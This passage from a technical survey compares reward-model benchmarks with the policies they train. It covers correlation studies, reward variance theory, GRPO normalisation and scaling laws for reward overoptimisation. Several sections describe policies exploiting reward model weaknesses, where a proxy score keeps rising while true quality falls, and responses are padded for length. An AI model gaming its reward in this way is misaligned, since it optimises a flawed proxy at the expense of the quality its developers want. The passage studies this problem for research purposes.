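| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
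| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Probably 8 | Several | Best-of-5 | Three benchmarks | Positive |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best-of-N | Another reward model's score | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | Another reward model's score | 0.64 |
| Huo and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | PPO | Win rates | Above 0.8 |

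These correlations depend heavily on how much the reward models differ in quality. If some are useless and others excellent, almost any test will predict which ones train good policies. Contrastive pre-training usually changes accuracy by a few points, so it matters more whether a benchmark can rank reward models that are all fairly good.

### Nine reward models and the votes of users

Frick and colleagues picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the chosen response was the one it scored highest, and the rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. Training with DPO on each reward model's pairs produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. For six days in September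 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies' answers without knowing which model had written them.

The best policy, trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model called Athene, reached an Arena score of 1216. The worst, trained with Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, reached 1172. On the Arena's usual scale, users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error. The size of the reward model was a poor predictor of the policy's score, even within one family. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

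The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. But with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and categories before singling out this one. A single reward model can also change the result a lot. On the part of the benchmark with checkable answers, the published average accuracies correlate at about 0.60 with the Arena scores, and without the larger Athene model the figure drops to about 0.33. (Four of the study's authors also helped to build Athene.)

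Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training slightly better than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. Nine reward models are far too few to establish such a small difference, although the same pattern appeared for nearly every metric. The survey *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) likewise favours leaderboards that look for shortcomings over ones that average scores.

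DPO may also be an easy test for a reward model. The reward model only ranks responses that the starting policy wrote, so it never has to score the unfamiliar text that a policy may produce later in PPO.

### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N but not PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model with the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example responses. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and the researchers deliberately chose a weak policy. They had also tried three stronger policies, but these produced so many correct responses among the 16 that the choice of reward model made less difference. Scores on RewardBench 2's factuality questions predicted the overall result best, and scores on its mathematics questions were particularly good at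 predicting results in mathematics and coding.

The PPO results look very different. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks. The table groups the 17 reward models by backbone and training data.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
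| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, while the trained policies' scores differ by at most 1.2. The policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 was slightly better than the one trained with the reward model that scored 68.5. Malik and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can roughly identify bad reward models, but that PPO results level off once a reward model is decent.

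Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the published RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. This depends on the three bad models, which the team had trained on preference data with flipped labels. Among the other 14, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of −0.72 with PPO results and +0.65 with best-of-16 selection results. The negative correlation mostly reflects differences between the groups, since there is no clear relation within the first group.

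The three reward models with a Llama Instruct backbone scored highest on RewardBench 2, on the original RewardBench, and on the part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark with checkable answers. Accuracy on the human votes in that benchmark predicted the results of training somewhat better, because the Llama group was level with the best of the others instead of ahead, but it still didn't identify the reward models that trained the best policies.

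Best-of-N results are no substitute for PPO results either, since the two correlate at −0.54 among the 14 reward models. This weakens the case for benchmarks validated only with best-of-N selection. Zhou and colleagues tested RMB this way, using five responses per prompt and three outside benchmarks, because they considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable. RMB scores correlated positively with the best-of-N results, generally more strongly for its lists than for its pairs, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated poorly. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that higher scores went with larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, also used best-of-N, with similarity to a reference text as the outcome. All three benchmarks may predict how well a reward model selects responses, but whether they predict the results of training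 remains largely untested.

Among the top ten reward models on RMB, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.57. A model's position in the combined ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether it would train a more helpful or a more harmless policy.

### When the reward model and the policy have different backbones

The Llama group did so badly in PPO that Malik and colleagues advise building a reward model on a backbone from the same lineage as the policy. Among reward models trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, one with a Tulu backbone scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's score by 6.3 points. Two with a Llama Instruct backbone scored 72.6 and 72.1 on the benchmark but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 and 1.7 points. The gap remained when the team lowered the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325.

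Both backbones, however, descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out backbones such as Qwen because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently. Their results show that a small difference in lineage can do a lot of harm, but they did not test different model families. POLAR's experiments did, and its InternLM-based reward models clearly improved Llama and Qwen policies. So a mismatch does not always prevent a gain, and the evidence that it can prevent one comes from three reward models and one policy.

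The cause is also unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own backbone or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models do. In PPO every response comes from the policy, so a uniform bonus or penalty for that policy's text would cancel out. But a reward model that favours particular habits of Llama Instruct could pull the Tulu policy towards those habits without improving its answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

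Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a backbone that suits the policy, instead of downloading the finished model. For contrastive pre-training, this means repeating the contrastive stage for each new lineage, which takes little compute with web text but a great deal with POLAR.

### How much policies differ at similar accuracy

The RewardBench 2 data contain several pairs of reward models that have similar accuracy but produced different results when used for training. For example, of two models trained on different data, one scored 67.1 and raised the policy's score by 2.9 points, while the other scored 68.0 and raised it by 6.3. Wen and colleagues had already looked for such differences in results in a more controlled setting.

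They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each one, and optimised a policy against each. They then treated one reward model as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Repeating this with each of the ten in the leading role gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

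share of the gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the average true score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the copy, and π* is the policy optimised against the true measure. If optimising against the true measure raises the average true score from 1 to 3, and optimising against the copy raises it from 1 to 2, the share is one half.

Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this share moderately well, but policies whose reward models had similar accuracy could still differ considerably. If the copy with the highest accuracy is chosen each time, the average of 1/rank for its policy is 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Always choosing the best policy would give 1, and choosing among nine at random would give 0.31. Accuracy is useful for choosing a reward model, but the most accurate one often doesn't give the best policy. Prediction may be harder in practice,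 because real reward models also differ in their backbones and prompts. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which gave the policies unusual freedom to exploit errors in the reward models.

They also worked out what accuracy would imply if errors were completely random. Suppose a copy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variances σ_r² and σ². When a policy raises the copy's score, the share of the increase that is real is σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²). Wen and colleagues relate this to accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives a simple formula. With a for accuracy,

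real share of the increase = cos²(πa),

where π is now the number 3.14. At 60% accuracy about 10% of the increase is real, at 70% about 35%, at 80% about 65% and at 90% about 90%. Near 75% accuracy, one more percentage point adds about three points to the real share.

If reward models behaved like this, small differences in accuracy would matter and would predict results well, but some pairs in Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiments fell far from the curve. True scores hardly fell as selection became stronger when one reward model served as the true measure, but with another they fell noticeably for nearly every copy, including copies with similar accuracy. The errors of a real reward model are not independent noise, and accuracy measures only how many there are, not where they occur.

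### Newer proposals

Huo and colleagues propose testing a reward model by freezing it and training a small classifier on the hidden state from which it computes its score. The classifier predicts labels for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its accuracy on new responses shows how much information about each quality the hidden state contains. For each quality, this accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the trained policies' win rates on that quality.

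The result is promising, but the reward models were probably easy to rank. Huo and colleagues used two Llama backbones and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data probably improves both the hidden states and the policy, so an ordinary accuracy test might also have predicted the results well. The policy was another Llama model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the result holds across model families. The classifier also shows only what information is available, not how the reward model uses it to compute a score, so a model could represent verbosity perfectly and still reward padding.

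*R-Align* (2026) shows that accuracy can be a weak predictor of training results when reward models have similar scores. It studies generative reward models, which explain their judgments in words. On the HelpSteer3 test set, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and the correlation with the trained policies' results was only 0.37. A score that also checked the explanation had a correlation of 0.95. That score can't be used for the contrastively pre-trained reward models in earlier sections, because they output a number and no explanation.

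*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its benchmark of individual users' preferences have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks in the comparison have correlations of 0.14 or below. The published values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these results do not establish that any of the three benchmarks predicts the results of training.

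*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of several sizes for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on Arena-Hard, but larger reward models generally did better. The 72-billion-parameter reward model led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7-billion-parameter one on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. On coding tests, the difference was less than 1%.

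### What a more predictive benchmark would contain

During PPO, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, but the evidence is mixed on whether a benchmark made of those responses predicts results better. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.65 with test responses from the policy's starting model and 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-N, the correlation was higher with the original responses, at 0.75 against 0.64.

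How well accuracy predicted the results of training depended more on the quality of the responses in the test set than on which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the chosen response was among the best available and the rejected one was middling. For best-of-N, pairing a middling response with a poor one gave better predictions. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses, where the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. A fixed test set therefore becomes less relevant as the policy improves, so developers would need fresh samples during training.

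Another advantage of sampling from the policy is that the mistakes occur naturally. When Malik and colleagues built their factuality questions, reward models were better at detecting errors that a language model had made on request than errors it had made naturally. The scorers trained on altered captions had the same weakness. A benchmark with planted errors would overstate the accuracy of a reward model whose contrastive stage used similar errors.

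Using more responses per prompt also helps, but only a little. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses to five raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Replacing accuracy with the best ranking measure added about 0.02 more, and the margins of error were as large as these gains. Ranking five responses also takes more work than comparing two. When the total number of human comparisons stayed the same, extra responses helped to predict best-of-N results but made no significant difference for PPO. Cleaner labels may not help much either. Zhou and colleagues weighted RMB's pairs by how consistently two large language models agreed on them, and this did not improve prediction.

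The prompts used to train and test a reward model should resemble those in the policy's training run. The two Tulu-based reward models trained on other prompts gave clearly worse PPO results than their RewardBench 2 scores suggested, and Wen and colleagues found that test scores predicted PPO results steadily less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts. Matching the subject is not enough, however. Accuracy on mathematics questions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results in mathematics, perhaps because PPO trains on all subjects together and training on one affects the others.

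Finally, the chosen and rejected responses should be similar in length and style, so that a reward model cannot score well by preferring long or heavily formatted answers. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, the policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. Frick and colleagues' results also suggest that style matters. After they corrected the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before. Where exact matching is impractical, a benchmark could report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one, so that a length preference hidden by the average would show up in the lower of the two figures.

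A developer could build such a test from a few hundred training prompts with 16 responses each, which would take much less compute than a PPO run for every reward model. The developer could sensibly use it to discard poor candidates. But the gains from these changes are small, and no study has shown that a benchmark can reliably rank reward models whose accuracies are only a few points apart.

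## Why an accurate reward model can be a poor training signal

Preference accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

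### Reward variance

Their theorem concerns reward variance, which measures how much the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt differ:

reward variance = average over the policy's responses of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²,

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x. This equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn independently.

Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses to a prompt, one good, one middling and one bad, and two reward models score them.

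| Reward model | Good | Middling | Bad | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 67% | 0.20 |

The simplest policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Training changes each logit at the rate π(y) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)), so the good response's logit rises at 0.0033 under A and 0.21 under B. If the true qualities of the responses are 1, 0.5 and 0, average true quality at first rises 45 times as fast under B as under A, even though B ranks the middle response below the bad one.

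A language model has far too many possible responses to store a logit for each, but a similar argument applies. The gradient of the average score is

average over the policy's responses of (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the square root of the reward variance times the typical length of ∇ log π. If the variance is close to zero, the gradient is too. This alone would not make training slow, since the gradient could grow quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives also shrink with the variance, which prevents such growth. The training time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, on any prompt, is therefore at least

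constant · V^(−1/3),

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The result covers true quality as well as the reward model's own score, and it holds with or without a KL penalty. But it is only a lower bound, so low variance guarantees slow progress while high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

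Multiplying A's scores by 100 multiplies their variance by 10,000, which would solve the problem if training used exact gradients and a single prompt. In practice, trainers estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise in that estimate. When Razin and colleagues tried this scaling in preliminary experiments, they saw the same trends as before.

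### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems for the simple policy with one logit per response. The first shows that a reward model of almost any accuracy can make training fast or slow. Their slow example with perfect accuracy puts all the scores in the right order but keeps them within a tiny range. The fast one gives a score of 1 to one good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. Its accuracy is close to zero, yet the policy soon learns to produce the good response, provided that it already does so occasionally. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

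The second theorem shows that the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Suppose a prompt has two excellent responses, and each of two reward models gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first response but almost never the second gets a clear signal from the first reward model. The second reward model gives nearly all of that policy's responses the same score, so the policy hardly learns from it. The results are reversed for a policy that often writes the second response but almost never the first. This could explain some of the trouble that Malik and colleagues had with reward models from a different lineage than the policy, though they did not test it.

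### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues measured true quality with the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, because these take little compute to produce. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model fine-tuned on example responses. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 preference pairs, varying the share of pairs that contained the policy's own responses. A sixth, artificial reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the prompts, which didn't change how it ranked the responses to any prompt.

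They then rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which do not help a policy choose a response.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
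|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation. True quality rose much more slowly with the artificial reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, even the unaltered true scores worked less well than one of the trained reward models. The imperfect reward models lost this advantage with longer training because their policies stopped improving sooner.

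Across the six reward models other than the true scores, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first epoch's rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true quality. But these correlations depend heavily on the one artificial model. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot show which property mattered.

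The correlation between reward variance and true quality was also weaker in three repeats, with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data or another measure of true quality. It was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39, which could easily be chance with six reward models. The correlation between reward variance and the score used for training stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Reward variance thus seems to predict how fast a policy increases the reward it is trained on, but accuracy is still needed for that increase to improve true quality. An average of variance and accuracy predicted true quality better than variance alone in all four settings, although in one of them the correlation was only 0.29.

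Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against four public reward models. The table gives the rise in true quality for three of the policies, with reward variance in brackets.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.124 (0.32) |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.105 (0.26) |
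| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.097 (0.30) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 (0.55) | 0.274 (0.64) | 0.101 (0.34) |

The best reward model depends on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for the fine-tuned Llama and the smallest for the Instruct version. Reward variance is consistent with this reversal, since it was higher for RM-Tulu-V2-8B than for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B with the fine-tuned Llama and lower with the Instruct version.

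However, variance does not explain the Pythia results. The two GRM models were equally accurate on Pythia's responses, at 70.0%, but the one with the lower variance gave the larger gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but never gave the best result, because it was the least accurate on the policies' responses. Once variance is reasonably high, a small increase evidently doesn't make a reward model better.

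### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, the algorithm Fan and colleagues used with their web-trained reward models, replaces each score in a prompt's group of responses by

(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

In the three-response example, A's scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and B's become 1.41, −0.82 and −0.59. With true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, average quality now rises about 22% faster under A than under B, because A ranks every pair correctly.

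More generally, multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same positive number no longer has any effect under GRPO, apart from a tiny constant that some versions add to the denominator. GRPO would treat the artificial reward model almost exactly like the true scores it came from. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, so they did not test whether their most striking result holds with GRPO.

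They also sampled only two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores. Apart from any effect of the KL penalty, only the ranking of each pair could have mattered in these runs. Yet the two GRM models, which were equally accurate on Pythia's responses, raised its true quality by 0.131 and 0.067. Which pairs a reward model gets wrong must therefore matter as well as how many, as Wen and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

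Under GRPO, the remaining problem with low reward variance is noise. Suppose irrelevant details of wording shift each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bad response then outscores the good one 39% of the time under A, but almost never under B. GRPO rescales A's scores to the same spread whether or not they are in the right order, so the policy often takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction. Consistent with this, *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of the estimated gradient that, for a given level of noise, is proportional to 1 divided by the reward variance.

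*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports this problem in practice. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's responses when training used a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

The division can also speed up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as taking larger steps on prompts where the objective is flatter, and proves the speedup under certain assumptions. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the benefit was largest in the middle of training, while early on, noisy gradients could hide it.

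*MMR1* (2025) claims that the link between reward variance and progress carries over to GRPO once the constants are adjusted. This cannot be true for scores on an arbitrary scale, since scaling them down lowers the variance without changing the update. It is more plausible for rewards of 0 and 1, where the variance depends only on how often the policy succeeds. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong.

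With GRPO, low reward variance is harmful mainly when the gaps between scores are no larger than the noise. An accuracy test on the policy's own responses would detect this, because many of the rankings would be wrong. The same test could miss harmful low variance with PPO or RLOO, which do not rescale rewards separately for each prompt.

### Where the variance comes from

High variance can also come from differences unrelated to quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports the scores a first-generation Skywork reward model gave to answers when the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored lower than Jack Sock, who won nothing that year and scored −18.8. A policy trained on such scores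 would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

Their remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is and group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart. Responses in a group then get the same reward, which removes much of the meaningless variance. In tests of mathematics and instruction following, policies trained on grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the original scores, and were often much better.

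Some errors can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the group behind the variance theorem, studies policies that get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.08, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time and then takes a very long time to move away from it.

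If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response stands out and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. In this example, the policy reaches the best response sooner even though the mistake lowers the starting reward variance from 0.81 to 0.04. B makes the same kind of mistake in the three-response example.

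Shang and colleagues used this to define a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They report similar results with GRPO.

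### The accuracy paradox

The claim that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training predates this theory. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that policies do best with reward models of moderate accuracy. Its experiments used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models used Longformer, an older network for long texts, and judged relevance, factuality or completeness. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the range.

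The study's design does not support a general rule. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, evaluated the policies. They were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so improvements they could not detect would not have counted in a policy's favor. No human readers checked the results.

Chen and colleagues also picked the best result from many reward models and reported only one random seed. If accuracy had no effect, the best of 20 policies would come from the most accurate reward model only one time in 20, and usually from one of middling accuracy. They stopped runs when the KL divergence passed a threshold, so some policies may have trained longer than others.

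They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but this is hard to square with their having measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. Reward variance is not a consistent explanation either. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. (They compared rewards over the course of training, which is different from comparing responses to a single prompt.)

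Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Later studies with more reward models found that accuracy predicts training results imperfectly, but they did not find that intermediate accuracy works best. The theory of Razin and colleagues does not imply this either. Other things being equal, a more accurate reward model is still the better choice.

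### What this predicts for contrastive pre-training

Contrastive training widens the gap between the scores of matching and mismatched outputs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that reward variance is equivalent to the average squared gap between scores, but the theorem concerns the policy's own responses. Their scores can stay close together even when the gaps in the contrastive data become very large.

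This problem is likely when the negatives come from other prompts. A policy's responses are nearly all on topic, so a reward model that has mostly learned relevance should give them similar scores. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" ideally scored only 0.7 above "Sydney", so a policy that gives each answer half the time has a reward variance of just 0.12. Fan and colleagues' web-trained reward models fit this description. Their GRPO runs would not have shown a difference in scale, but any noise in the scores would have done more damage.

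POLAR's contrastive stage compares different models' responses to the same prompt, so the resulting reward model is more likely to give different scores to responses that are all on topic. If this raises reward variance, it could help explain why two of Dou and colleagues' reward models trained such different policies despite having almost the same accuracy. However, some of POLAR's variance has little to do with quality, as in the "strawberry" example, where two correct answers received very different scores.

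It is unclear whether anyone has measured the reward variance of these models, so the link to contrastive pre-training remains a hypothesis. Testing it would take little compute. Razin and colleagues needed only ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and Dou and colleagues could score a similar sample with POLAR and with the version that skipped the contrastive stage. They would also need labels showing which responses are equally good, to find out how much of any extra variance reflects quality.

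## Reward overoptimisation

Reward variance affects how fast a policy improves. A separate question is how far optimisation can go before the policy's true quality starts to fall. Most measurements of this limit follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which uses a large reward model in place of human judges.

### A reward model in place of people

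Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the standard of true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N selection and PPO without a KL penalty. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

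One example is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selection picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a swirling tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model appears to judge riddles poorly. Its score stands in for human judgment, so the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model makes.

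### Where the two curves peak

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, this divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For best-of-N sampling with N = 32, the KL divergence from the initial policy is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 nats, so its square root, d, is 1.58. Doubling d to 3.16 takes about 60,000 responses per prompt, the largest number Gao and colleagues used.

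If the starting policy's average gold score is set to zero, the average score R after optimisation is approximately

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the peak heights.

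| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain back to zero (d) | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is its position.)

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or N is about 1,400. The gain at N = 32 is 1.08, so a test that stops there would show no overoptimisation. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = 10.3, a KL divergence of 106. Lowering b by 10% raises the KL divergence at the peak to 223, because the peak d depends exponentially on a/b. A small improvement in a reward model can therefore allow much longer training.

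Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000. It was a good predictor of the results they later collected, up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for the same improvement, because each step changes the policy produced by the previous one. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

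### What reward model size and data change

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, which delays and raises the peak. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted all model sizes, so the benefit of larger models came entirely from their smaller *b*.

More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients a and b followed no simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. Repeating data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693).

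The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The simplest account of reward model errors is the independent noise in Wen and colleagues' formula. Under that account, true quality would never fall, so the fall in the gold score rules it out. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of b, to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

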